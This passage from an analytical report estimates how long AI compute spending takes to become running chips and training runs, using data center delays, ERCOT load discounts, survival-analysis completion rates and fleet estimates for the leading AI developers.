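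The fuel cells still needed gas from a new pipeline, which the operator had contracted to open on 15 August 2026. In March, New Mexico refused to let the pipeline cross state land. In April, staff at the federal energy regulator objected that the project lacked a historic preservation approval. The deadline for resolving the objection passed in May, and the regulator opened a full review of alternative routes. Oracle was still telling investors in June it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis's date of 2029 is a forecast, so the length of the delay is not yet known.

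### Evidence from the second half of 2026

CoreWeave's results support SemiAnalysis's view that many sites were on time. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues expected CoreWeave to have 1.7 GW of active power at the end of 2026, but it reached that level by the end of September. Microsoft's own Fairwater site opened early, while capacity it expected from other companies arrived late, which fits the difference between the 1% and 5% revisions.

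In June, SynMax found that several projects were ahead of public expectations for the next few quarters, but that companies had deferred about 4.5 GW to late 2027. These changes would improve the 2026 on-time record but make the 2027 schedule harder to meet.

Projects due in 2027 were already showing signs that they might open late. In January, 79% showed no land clearing, according to SynMax. By the time of the Financial Times report in April, 60% had not begun construction, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*. Half of the projects originally due in the last quarter of 2025 had cleared their land by June 2024, but SynMax found that many projects due in the last quarter of 2027 had not done so by the equivalent date.

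Market totals do not settle the disagreement. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports that capacity in the primary data center markets reached 10.9 GW in the first half of 2026, with only 1.4% vacant, but that total covers all existing capacity and is not compared with what developers had promised for the year. A fair test would require a list of sites and their promised opening dates, fixed before 2026 began. Even with that list, nobody could confirm before April 2027 that a site due in December 2026 was more than three months late.

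### How the Texas grid operator discounts requests

Grid operators face the same problem when companies request power for sites they may never build. In March 2026, ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, was tracking requests for about 410 GW from large users, about 87% of it for data centers (ERCOT, 2026). Knuhtsen and colleagues put the state's record peak demand at about 85 GW.

A 2023 state law led ERCOT to accept requests without a signed connection agreement if an officer of the local utility vouched for them in a letter. Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel (2025), in *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes*, explain how ERCOT then used past results to reduce the totals:

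- Data centers due in 2022 to 2024 drew 49.8% of the power they had requested, so ERCOT cuts new data center requests to 49.8%.
- Of the load backed by officer letters and due in 2024, 55.4% was in service by February 2025, so ERCOT cuts such requests to 55.4%.
- New large loads started about 220 days late on average, so ERCOT assumes a delay of 180 days.

A 100 MW data center backed only by a letter receives both cuts:

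100 × 0.554 × 0.498 ≈ 27.6 MW.

The utilities' 2025 forecast for 2030 included 55 GW of additional data center load backed by letters. This method reduces that to about 15 GW.

ERCOT uses different discounts for different purposes. For transmission planning, ERCOT (2025) counts signed contracts in full and assumes no delay, but discounts requests backed by officer letters. For forecasting its own fee income, where an overestimate would leave it short of money, it assumes a 365-day delay and counts only 20% of the energy from officer-letter loads.

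These percentages reflect low power use as well as lateness, since a data center that opens on time but draws only 70% of the power it requested also adds to the shortfall. The 55.4% also partly reflects the early cutoff. A load due after mid-July 2024 and delayed by the average 220 days would still have been off in February 2025, although it might start soon afterward. Applying the 180-day delay on top of this percentage therefore counts some of the lateness twice.

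In 2026, ERCOT moved from discounting load forecasts based on past results toward testing whether projects were ready. The utilities' data implied a peak demand of 367,790 MW in 2032, and ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered the state regulator two ways to lower that forecast. One used the share of expected computing loads that had started by March 2026. The other, which ERCOT preferred and the regulator chose in June, used a new screening process called Batch Zero.

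Batch Zero sorts requests of 75 MW or more into mature projects that need no further study, projects that ERCOT will study, and projects that must wait for a later round. ERCOT (2026) expected just over 100 GW of the 450 GW requested to fall into the first two groups. The forecast uses only the mature projects. Knuhtsen and colleagues reached a similar total by classing 311 GW of the 410 GW requested earlier as "phantom" demand, which leaves 99 GW. The agreement is encouraging, but both screens use similar signs of readiness. Batch Zero is also the first process of its kind, so there is no record of how much of the load that passes opens on time.

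Most of the projects behind ERCOT's large-load requests are not due yet, so the share of requested power now in use is a misleading completion rate. lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unofficial compilation, puts that share at 0.9%. It also lists 9,042 MW that ERCOT had approved to switch on by March 2026 and 3,883 MW observed running. If the approved total includes the running load, 43% of approved power was in use. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) measures running load by each site's highest consumption so far, so a site that is still filling its data halls counts only in part.

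### Completion rates that keep unfinished projects

An analyst can avoid many of these problems by fixing the list of projects and their promised dates in advance. The on-time completion rate is then

capacity running by its promised date ÷ all capacity promised for that date.

Large sites should be split into phases, because a simple count of projects treats a whole campus as either open or late. At the end of 2025, Nebius's New Jersey campus had about 25 of its promised 100 MW running, a completion rate of about 25%.

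The median slip is harder to calculate because some projects are still unfinished when the analyst checks. In a hypothetical group of ten equal-sized projects, six have opened, and they were 0, 0, 2, 3, 5 and 8 months late. Three are unfinished and already 4, 6 and 10 months late. The developer canceled the tenth.

Dropping the four unopened projects gives a median slip of 2.5 months and an on-time rate of 33%. Both figures are too favorable, because the slowest projects are the most likely to be excluded. Counting all ten projects lowers the on-time rate to 20%.

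For the median, the Kaplan–Meier method from medical statistics uses each unfinished project for as long as the analyst has observed it. At each delay when a project opens, the analyst multiplies the share still waiting by

1 − (projects opening at that delay ÷ projects still under observation and unopened just before it).

An unfinished project leaves the calculation after its current delay. The canceled project stays in throughout, since it will never open.

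| Months late | Unopened just before | Opening | Share still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 80% |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 70% |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 48% |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 32% |

The median delay is five months, the point at which the share of projects still waiting to open first falls below half. That is twice the figure from finished projects alone. If fewer than half of the projects had opened, the analyst might be able to say only that the median was longer than the delays observed so far.

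The method assumes that an unfinished project is as likely to open soon as other projects that have been delayed as long. That is doubtful for a site without power or permits, so it helps to calculate separate results for ready and speculative projects. Old projects that have never started also need to stay in the data. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* counted 149 data center projects announced in 2023 and 387 announced in 2024 that had not begun construction.

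ERCOT reports an average delay of 220 days but does not explain in its presentation how it counted loads that had not yet started. If it left them out, the true average delay is longer than 220 days, and the 180 days in its forecast is too short by more than 40 days.

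## From running chips to training computation

Once a data center is running, its contribution to a new AI model depends on how the developer uses it. The same chips can train a model, run small experiments or answer users' questions. Outsiders can estimate the speed of the chips fairly well, but they know much less about how many are used for a particular model.

### The arithmetic of a training run

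The total computation in a training run is

training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds × share of the fleet assigned to the run.

Consider a site with 100 MW of IT power, about the size of one building at Abilene, filled with GB200 servers. Epoch AI's figures for these servers imply about 48,000 chips, or 121,000 H100e. The peak speed of the site is therefore

121,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

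If the developer assigns the whole site to one run for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 35% utilization, the run performs

2.4 × 10²⁰ × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

This peak speed is for 8-bit arithmetic. Many training runs use 16-bit numbers, which halve the peak. Comparing a 16-bit peak with an 8-bit one can make a slower site look faster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts the 16-bit peak of xAI's Colossus at 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in March 2025, a little below the GB200 site's 8-bit peak. In 8-bit arithmetic, the 200,000 chips at Colossus reach about 4.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, 65% more than the GB200 site.

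Utilization also varies with the type of training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of existing data. For reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own answers, they assume 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. These ranges are lower because generating the answers uses the chips less efficiently. All of these assumptions are for an older Nvidia chip, the H800, and GB200 servers may perform differently.

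The table changes one factor at a time and keeps the others at their values in the example. The ranges for run length and share of the site are illustrative.

| Factor | Range | Training FLOP | High result ÷ low result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network and other IT overhead | 1.35 to 1.00 | 5.5 to 7.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.35 |
| Number format | 16-bit or 8-bit | 3.3 to 6.5 × 10²⁶ | 2 |
| Length of run | 60 to 120 days | 4.3 to 8.7 × 10²⁶ | 2 |
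| Utilization | 15% to 35% | 2.8 to 6.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.3 |
| Share of the site | 10% to 100% | 0.65 to 6.5 × 10²⁶ | 10 |

The share of the site used for training has the largest effect on the run's total computation. If the chips come online a month late and the developer keeps the original end date, the planned 90-day run lasts only 60 days and its computation falls by a third, to 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Assigning half of the site to other work would reduce the computation more.

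The same formula applies to growth rates. Pilz and colleagues found that the 16-bit performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, while the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If both rates held over the same period, the remaining 1.6- to 2-fold annual growth must have come from longer runs, lower-precision arithmetic, better utilization or the use of several sites at once. Training compute can grow faster than the hardware for a while, but utilization and the share of a fleet used for training cannot exceed 100%.

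### Inferring OpenAI's fleet from its power

Developers rarely disclose which chips they use, so analysts infer their fleets from other figures. The most useful are the year-end power capacities that OpenAI has disclosed, which roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 GW in 2023 to 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025.

To convert power into chips, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI added Nvidia chips each year in the proportions in which Nvidia sold them, after allowing for the deployment lag. OpenAI mostly rents on long contracts, so older chips stay in the fleet. The proportions have to be measured by power rather than by number of chips, so if Nvidia sold a million H100s that need 1,500 watts each and a million older A100s that need 1,000 watts each, H100s would account for 60% of the added power.

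By the end of 2025, the model has about 1.5 Hopper chips for every Blackwell chip. That mix provides roughly 945 H100e per megawatt, so 1.9 GW would be about 1.8 million H100e. The full model also accounts for A100s and possible errors in the disclosed figure, and its central estimate is 1.74 million H100e.

| End of year | Disclosed power | Estimate from power (90% interval) | Estimate from spending (90% interval) |
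|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 0.10 million H100e | |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 0.38 million (0.28 to 0.49) | 0.51 million (0.30 to 0.77) |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19) | 1.64 million (1.14 to 2.41) |

Power grew 9.5-fold in two years, but estimated compute grew 17-fold because newer chips perform more operations per watt.

The spending estimate starts from press reports that OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Spending was rising, so OpenAI was paying more in December 2025 than the yearly total suggests. If the growth was steady, the rate at the end of the year was about $24.4 billion a year. Epoch AI's result then corresponds to a price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour:

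$24.4 billion ÷ (8,760 hours × $1.70) ≈ 1.64 million H100e.

At $1.50 an hour, the same spending would rent 1.86 million H100e.

The two estimates for the end of 2025 differ by only 6%, which is reassuring because a mistake in OpenAI's power figure would not affect the spending estimate. The agreement also supports reading 1.9 GW as IT power. If it were facility power, the total would be just over 1 million H100e, which is below the spending estimate's 90% interval.

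The agreement at the end of 2025 may be partly luck, because the spending estimate for a year earlier is about a third higher than the power estimate. Both methods probably leave out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could add as much as about 25%. They also measure the capacity available to OpenAI, some of which may be idle at times.

The intervals matter more than the central estimates for measuring the lag. OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold in 2025. At that rate, the power estimate's 90% interval covers more than four months of growth, and the spending estimate's interval covers six months. Neither method is precise enough to show whether OpenAI's chips started running one quarter or two quarters after their sale.

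Anthropic's figures agree less well. An OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Google and Amazon chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's. The memo may also be biased because it describes a competitor. Epoch AI relies mainly on the power figure and estimates 1.19 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million.

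### The frontier developers' share of world compute

The frontier developers, which build the most capable models, use less than half of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the five developers that probably had the most compute at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
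| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million H100e | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million H100e | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million H100e | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million H100e | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The central estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100e. If chips take one quarter to deploy, that is 38% of the 16 million running worldwide. If they take two quarters, the world total falls to 12 million, and the developers' total falls to about 5.6 million, or 47%, because Google and Meta would also have fewer chips running. The developers' share is therefore probably under half with either lag.

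The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are the least certain because Google and Meta also use AI chips for much else. Google said its cloud business received about half of the company's machine learning compute in 2025. Meta needs many chips for the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI estimates that each lab received roughly half of its parent company's running compute, but the plausible range is about a third to two-thirds for DeepMind and a third to four-fifths for Meta's lab.

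World capacity is also a poor guide to how fast frontier compute grows. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's roughly quadrupled. If two leading developers with a combined 20% share kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world total kept tripling, they would hold about 80% of the total within five years. After that, their growth would have to slow to nearly the world rate, and delays in bringing new chips online would limit them more directly.

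A developer can also gain compute without any new chips coming online. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, and part of its successor, Colossus 2. The Colossus 1 chips were already running, so the deal gave Anthropic more compute and SpaceXAI less, while the world total stayed the same.

### Training, experiments and serving users

Each developer divides its chips between research and development (R&D) and inference for users. R&D includes the final training run, which produces the released model, as well as experiments, generating artificial training data, and training models that the developer never releases.

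| Developer and period | R&D compute | Compute for serving users | Final training runs as a share of R&D compute spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion | Most of the remaining $1.8 billion | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | No estimate |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion (60%) | $2.7 billion (40%) | No estimate |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most of $8.9 billion | Less than a third | No estimate |
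| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | | 12.3% |

The most recent figures come from Anthropic's IPO filing. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports an estimate that serving customers took less than a third of the company's compute in the first half of 2026. The estimate of Anthropic's inference share for 2025 is less direct. Epoch AI derived the $2.7 billion from a reported 40% gross margin on $4.5 billion of revenue, treating the whole cost of that revenue as inference compute.

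Anthropic's computing costs were $5.6 billion in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). That leaves about $3.3 billion of the half-year total for the first quarter. The rent for Colossus, set at $1.25 billion a month, could account for much of the increase. A jump in a developer's computing bill is therefore weak evidence that new data centers have opened.

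Denain and Wu found the shares for MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, by comparing their disclosed R&D compute spending with the estimated cost of training their released models. The cost of a run is

training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

For the GB200 example, this gives about $340 million at the $3.30 an hour that SemiAnalysis found in August 2025. OpenAI spent about $480 million on all its final training runs in 2024.

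The estimates for the two Chinese companies are rough. A single video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's training cost, and without the Hailuo models the company's share falls to 12.2%. All three shares measure spending rather than FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

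Even so, only a small share of a large fleet trains the models that users see. If OpenAI put half of its end-of-2025 fleet into R&D and a tenth of that into final runs, as in 2024, final runs would use an average of 5% of the fleet, or about 87,000 H100e. That is less than the single 100 MW site in the example. But the runs need not be spread evenly over the year. OpenAI could reach the same average by using a fifth of the fleet for about three months, enough for 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 35% utilization.

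A larger fleet does not always lead to a larger final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, although its R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A larger run would have taken more time, and competition gave OpenAI a reason to release the model sooner. An analyst who inferred OpenAI's running compute from its final training runs would have wrongly concluded that the fleet had shrunk.

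### From a running cluster to a released model

Training and releasing a model takes time on top of the conversion lag. After a cluster opens, the developer may run experiments before the main training run, then refine and test the model before release.

Colossus, the group of data centers that xAI built near Memphis, Tennessee, has one of the best-documented timelines. Epoch AI bases the chip counts largely on company statements, but it estimated some of the dates itself.

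| Phase | Chips | Running by |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first phase | 100,000 Hoppers | September 2024 |
| Colossus 1, second phase | 100,000 Hoppers | About February 2025 |
| Colossus 1, later addition | 30,000 Blackwells | End of 2025 |
| Colossus 2, first phase | 110,000 Blackwells | October 2025 |
| Colossus 2, second phase | 110,000 Blackwells | April 2026 |

xAI trained its earlier model Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle. It trained Grok 3 on Colossus and released it in February 2025, about five months after the first phase opened. Running for all of that time at 35% of their 16-bit peak, the first 100,000 chips would have performed about 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Their real contribution to Grok 3 was probably smaller, since xAI also needed time to refine and test the model.

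The five-month delay is counted from the first phase. Epoch AI estimates that the second phase was complete around when Grok 3 came out, so counting from the full 200,000 chips would give almost no delay. Some second-phase chips may have helped train it, because xAI was probably switching them on gradually. Epoch AI assumes that about two-thirds of them were running at the end of 2024, but it got that figure by interpolating between the two dates.

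In late 2024, Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s that it said would train frontier models. Its largest disclosed training run of 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s, less than a third of the cluster's chips if the run took place there. Meta never released Behemoth, so an average based only on released models would leave it out.

Denain and Wu assume a gap of one quarter between a company's spending on R&D compute and the release of the resulting model. They chose this gap to match two sets of records, so it does not confirm or contradict the five months for Grok 3. The gap may differ between companies, since a small model needs a shorter training run and a developer can delay the release of a finished model.

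The match becomes much harder for clusters that opened in late 2025 and 2026, because developers disclose less about how they trained their models. Epoch AI notes that data on the training compute of closed frontier models is limited after early 2025. For Colossus 2, an outsider can date both phases but cannot tell how many of the chips trained a given Grok model, or for how long. SpaceX has also rented part of its capacity to Anthropic and agreed to provide Google with 110,000 GPUs from October 2026, so total capacity no longer shows how much SpaceXAI can use.

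Amazon's campus in Indiana has a clearer main user, but the models trained there are no easier to identify. Epoch AI estimates that the campus had 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and added about 200,000 in the first half of 2026, mainly or entirely for Anthropic. Forlini reports that Anthropic has software that distributes its work across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips at several cloud providers. The release of a Claude model therefore does not show that the Indiana chips trained it, and they may have been serving users instead.

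When a developer does disclose how many chips a training run used, that number is a lower limit on the compute the developer has running, and it can be far below the total. The 32,000 H100s used to train Behemoth were less than 6% of the 562,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates Meta had running at the end of 2024.

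## Estimating the lag from the combined data

No single record covers spending from announcement to operation, so analysts have to combine several records to estimate the lag. The simplest way is to take the amount of compute that vendors have sold and estimate how much of it is running.

### From past sales to running compute

A chip that takes two quarters to deploy is running today only if the vendor sold it at least two quarters ago. Let w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on be the shares of sold compute that wait zero, one, two or more quarters. Then

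running compute = w₀ × (total sold by today) + w₁ × (total sold by one quarter ago) + w₂ × (total sold by two quarters ago) + …

The shares of compute that wait each number of quarters add up to 1. By the end of 2025, vendors had sold about 20 million H100e, up from 16 million one quarter earlier and 12 million two quarters earlier. If half of all compute waits one quarter after sale and half waits two, about 14 million H100e were running at the end of 2025.

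If sales grow steadily and every chip waits the same time L, the formula shortens to

running ÷ sold = e^(−gL),

where g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. For a stock that triples every year, as the world's did in 2025, g is about 1.10. The share running is then 76% with a lag of one quarter and 58% with a lag of two.

Epoch AI's estimates for Google and Meta show how well this shortcut formula works. Epoch AI counted back through each company's estimated purchases, while the formula uses only the growth in owned compute over all of 2025.

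| Company | Growth in 2025 | Formula, one quarter | Epoch AI's central estimate | Formula, two quarters to half a quarter | Epoch AI's 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 3.7-fold | 72% | 69% | 52% to 85% | 55% to 88% |
| Meta | 2.8-fold | 77% | 74% | 60% to 88% | 62% to 91% |

The formula comes within about 3 percentage points each time. Its central figures are slightly too high, probably because both companies bought more late in the year than steady growth implies. The comparison tests only the arithmetic, since both methods assume the same lag.

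The share running also depends on growth, so Epoch AI's central estimate for Meta rose from 68% at the end of 2024 to 74% a year later, even though the assumed lag stayed the same.

### Why uneven waits matter

Epoch AI's range of half a quarter to two quarters reflects uncertainty about a single lag applied to every chip. Actual lags vary between chips, and Epoch AI gives an extreme example in which two-thirds of chips sit in storage for a year and the rest start almost immediately.

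Suppose vendors have sold 900 chips so far, triple the 300 they had sold a year ago. A third of the 900, or 300 chips, started running immediately. Of the 300 sold at least a year ago, the two-thirds that had to wait have now started too, which adds 200. So 500 of the 900 chips are running, or 56%.

The mean wait in this example is 8 months. If every chip had waited exactly 8 months, only 48% would be running. A single lag of 6.4 months would give a share of 56%.

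This is because most of the chips ever sold are recent. The fast chips now running include those from this year's large sales, while the slow ones come only from the much smaller sales of earlier years. Fast chips therefore make up a third of all chips sold but 60% of those running.

When sales are growing, uneven waits always make the equivalent single lag shorter than the mean wait. For moderate differences between chips, a good approximation is

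equivalent lag ≈ mean wait − (g ÷ 2) × variance of the waits.

In the example, the variance is 0.22 (in years squared), so the approximation gives 6.5 months, close to the exact 6.4.

The effect is much smaller when most chips start quickly. In late 2025, installation at CoreWeave took weeks in a finished hall, but hardware for a delayed hall waited for months. This suggests a milder pattern, and the last row of the table shows a hypothetical version of it.

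| Pattern of waits | Mean wait | Share running, threefold growth | Equivalent single lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips wait 8 months | 8 months | 48% | 8 months |
| Two-thirds wait 12 months, one-third none | 8 months | 56% | 6.4 months |
| All chips wait 3 months | 3 months | 76% | 3 months |
| 80% wait 6 weeks, 20% wait 9 months | 3 months | 79% | 2.6 months |

With 20 million H100e sold, the last two rows differ by about 0.5 million H100e. Assuming a lag of two quarters instead of one changes the estimate by 4 million, so uneven waits are a smaller source of error unless many chips are stored for a long time.

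Using the median wait instead of the mean is riskier because the result can err in either direction. In the last row, the median is six weeks, which would imply that 87% of the compute is in operation instead of 79%. In Epoch AI's extreme example, the median is a year, which would imply only 33% instead of 56%.

### Distributed-lag regression

Economists have a standard way to estimate the distribution of delays when they cannot follow individual items. Hamilton explains it in *Estimating Lengths and Orders of Delays in System Dynamics Models* with the example of letters in the mail. If a post office knows how many letters people mailed and received each day, it can look for the weights that best predict the number received each day from the numbers mailed that day and earlier. The weight for day three is the probability that a letter takes three days, and the mean lag is the average number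 of days, weighted by these probabilities.

For AI spending, the equivalent equation is

compute added in quarter t = b × (w₀K(t) + w₁K(t−1) + … + wₙK(t−n)) + error,

where K is capital expenditure and b is the compute that a dollar eventually buys. A regression would choose b and the weights to fit the data as closely as possible.

Estimating each weight separately rarely works, because spending in one quarter looks much like spending in the next. The regression cannot tell which quarter's money produced the result, and small errors in the data cause large swings in the weights. In 1965 the economist Shirley Almon published a solution in a study of the lag between capital appropriations (money that a company's management has approved for investment) and actual expenditures. As Waud (2018), in *Almon Lag*, summarizes it, her technique estimates the weights with a polynomial, so that they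 lie on a smooth curve:

wᵢ = a₀ + a₁i + a₂i² + a₃i³ + a₄i⁴.

With a fourth-degree curve like this one, the regression needs only five numbers for the weights, whether the lag covers 6 quarters or 20.

Condon (1978) used the method at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco to test whether pollution rules had slowed industrial investment. He compared five heavily regulated industries with a control group of four others, before and after Congress passed most of the rules.

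| Group | Mean lag, 1953 to 1966 | Mean lag, 1967 to 1976 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated industries | 3.1 quarters | 5.5 quarters | 2.4 quarters |
| Control group | 3.3 quarters | 3.9 quarters | 0.6 quarters |

The lag also grew in the control group, so the rules can explain at most part of the increase in the regulated industries. The two increases differ by about 1.7 quarters.

The shape of the lag also changed. Spending in the regulated industries had a single peak in the earlier period but two in the later one, around the second and twelfth quarters after approval, which Condon attributed to early spending on equipment and delayed spending on plant. AI data centers probably have a similar pattern, since spending on chips leads to running compute much sooner than spending on buildings. An analyst would need at least a fourth-degree curve to find both peaks.

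A quarterly fit for AI would need several things that do not yet exist in public:

- a capex series that covers only AI, treats leases the same way throughout and removes changes in component prices
- a series of running compute whose dates do not already assume a lag
- many more quarters of data

The second requirement rules out much of the existing site data because Epoch AI filled in the dates using its 150-day and one-quarter assumptions. A regression on those dates would partly recover the assumptions.

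On the third point, Condon had 96 quarters of data, while an AI series that began in 2023 would have had 15 by September 2026. Estimating five numbers for the curve and one constant would use up much of the information in 15 observations. The encyclopedia article *Lags, Distributed* says that Almon's method gives no real guidance on how long a lag to allow or which degree of polynomial to use. Condon chose the maximum lag by trying values from 6 to 19 quarters and keeping the best fit, which is hard to do with so few observations.

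Adding companies is one way to get more observations, but some compute that opens in the first quarters of the data comes from spending before the data begin. Pakes and Griliches show in *Estimating Distributed Lags in Short Panels* that an analyst must then assume something about either how earlier spending relates to later spending or the shape of the lag. Large cloud companies published their capex long before the AI boom, so missing data on early spending are less of a problem here than the shortage of compute records.

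Differences in frequency between the series are easier to handle. Giles notes in *Explaining the Almon Distributed Lag Model* that Almon's approach is now also used in MIDAS models, which combine data of different frequencies. An analyst could use a MIDAS model to match quarterly capex with monthly estimates of site capacity.

### Why steady growth hides the lag

More data would not help if spending kept growing at a constant rate. If capex K grows exponentially and each dollar buys b units of compute after a delay of L years, then

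compute added now = b × e^(−gL) × K now,

where g is now the growth rate of spending. The data reveal the product b × e^(−gL) but neither of its parts. A long lag with cheap compute and a short lag with expensive compute produce the same figures.

In the hypothetical case below, spending doubles every year until 2026 and then stops growing. One analyst believes compute arrives after one year and costs $25,000 per H100e. Another believes it arrives after two years and costs $12,500.

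| Year | Spending | Compute added if the lag is one year | Compute added if the lag is two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $200 billion | 4 million H100e | 4 million H100e |
| 2026 | $400 billion | 8 million H100e | 8 million H100e |
| 2027 | $400 billion | 16 million H100e | 16 million H100e |
| 2028 | $400 billion | 16 million H100e | 32 million H100e |

The two analysts agree about every year until 2028. The only way to tell who is right is to see whether new compute stops growing one or two years after spending does.

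Knowing the price very accurately would also be enough to determine the lag. But the top of Epoch AI's price range for Nvidia's B200 chip is 27% above the bottom, which equals about four months of growth if spending doubles every year. So even for a single chip model, the uncertainty about price is enough to hide the whole deployment lag.

Condon's data were better suited to the method, because American business investment between 1953 and 1976 included several recessions and recoveries. AI spending has not yet had a comparable fall. When one comes, the lag may differ from the usual one. Zarnowitz (1973), in *Indicators and Stages of Investment in Plant and Equipment*, argued that investment lags probably lengthen late in a boom, when capital goods makers are short of capacity. He also pointed out that a backlog of old orders can keep construction going long after companies have cut new investment.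 Compute could therefore keep coming online for some time after announcements fall.

The alternative is to follow projects one by one. Hamilton notes that anyone who can mail 100 letters and count how many arrive each day does not need a regression, because the counts give the weights directly. For data centers, this means recording when each project started, when its chips arrived and when they began operating, and keeping unfinished projects in the sample. Satellite images already make this possible for construction. Outsiders rarely know when chips were delivered. Abilene is one of the few sites where companies gave dates for both the first racks and the first operation.

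### A combined estimate

A regression is not yet practical, so the best available estimate adds up the durations of the stages, separately for chips and for buildings. The lag is measured from annual guidance, such as the 2026 plan that Amazon published in February, to when the compute is running. All lags in the table are in months.

| Stage | Low | Middle | High | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
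| Guidance to average payment | 5 | 5 | 5 | Calculated from Amazon's plan, assuming even spending through the year |
| Chips: payment to operation | 1.5 | 3 | 6 | Epoch AI's assumed deployment lag |
| Buildings: payment to operation | 8 | 16 | 24 | Abilene's construction time (low), Amazon's statement (high), midpoint |
| Chip track, total | 6.5 | 8 | 11 | Sum |
| Building track, total | 13 | 21 | 29 | Sum |
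| Average with 68% spent on chips | 9 | 12 | 17 | Epoch AI's cost shares |
| Average with 50% spent on chips | 10 | 14.5 | 20 | Shares during rapid growth |

"Chips" here includes the rest of the servers and the network equipment. The spending-weighted lag is about 12 to 15 months, but it could be about 9 months if every stage is fast or 20 months if every stage is slow. The 9-to-20-month range covers plausible cases and is not a statistical interval.

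Construction time at Abilene is the only input that outsiders measured, using images and documents. The first building took 16 months. If we assume the developer spent the money evenly over that time, the average dollar was spent 8 months before the building opened. Amazon's range is the company's own statement, with no breakdown by component. Epoch AI's deployment lag is a judgment, and it starts at the vendor's sale, which may come somewhat before or after the cloud company pays.

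The two rows of averages differ because companies pay for buildings before they pay for chips. Epoch AI's cost shares describe a finished data center, but in a boom, companies are paying for the buildings of next year's larger sites and the chips of this year's smaller ones. In the middle case, they pay for buildings 13 months before chips. If the capacity opened doubles each year, the sites now under construction are about 2.1 times as large as those now receiving chips. Buildings then account for half of current spending, instead of the 32% they account for in a finished data center. Microsoft's spending was also split about evenly in the quarter to September 2025, although its long-lived assets include leases as well as its own buildings.

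The middle case implies that the average dollar is spent 7 to 10 months before what it paid for starts operating. An analyst could compare this lag with the one calculated from construction in progress. The building track is also in line with older research on investment in general. Federal Reserve economist Millar (2005) found that US investment takes at least four quarters to respond to new technology, and that up to eight more quarters can pass before the new capacity is productive. Eight quarters is also the top of Amazon's range.

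The average lag is for dollars spent, so applying it to total capex is a poor way to forecast compute, because a building adds no compute until it has chips. It is better to apply the chip track to chip spending, then check that enough data halls will be ready. On this basis, the chips in a plan published in February 2026 would start running around October 2026 on average, with a range from August 2026 to January 2027. Amazon's own chips are probably near the late end, because its fastest component takes 6 months.

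The lag for a single new site depends on the slower of its two tracks. It can take more than two years from the first spending on land to the first running chip, even though the average lag per dollar in the company's accounts is about a year. The estimate also assumes that sites open on schedule, but many announced sites open late or never open.

### Does the lag grow with scale?

In 2025 Epoch AI proposed that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. It reasoned that larger investments run into slower constraints.

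| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
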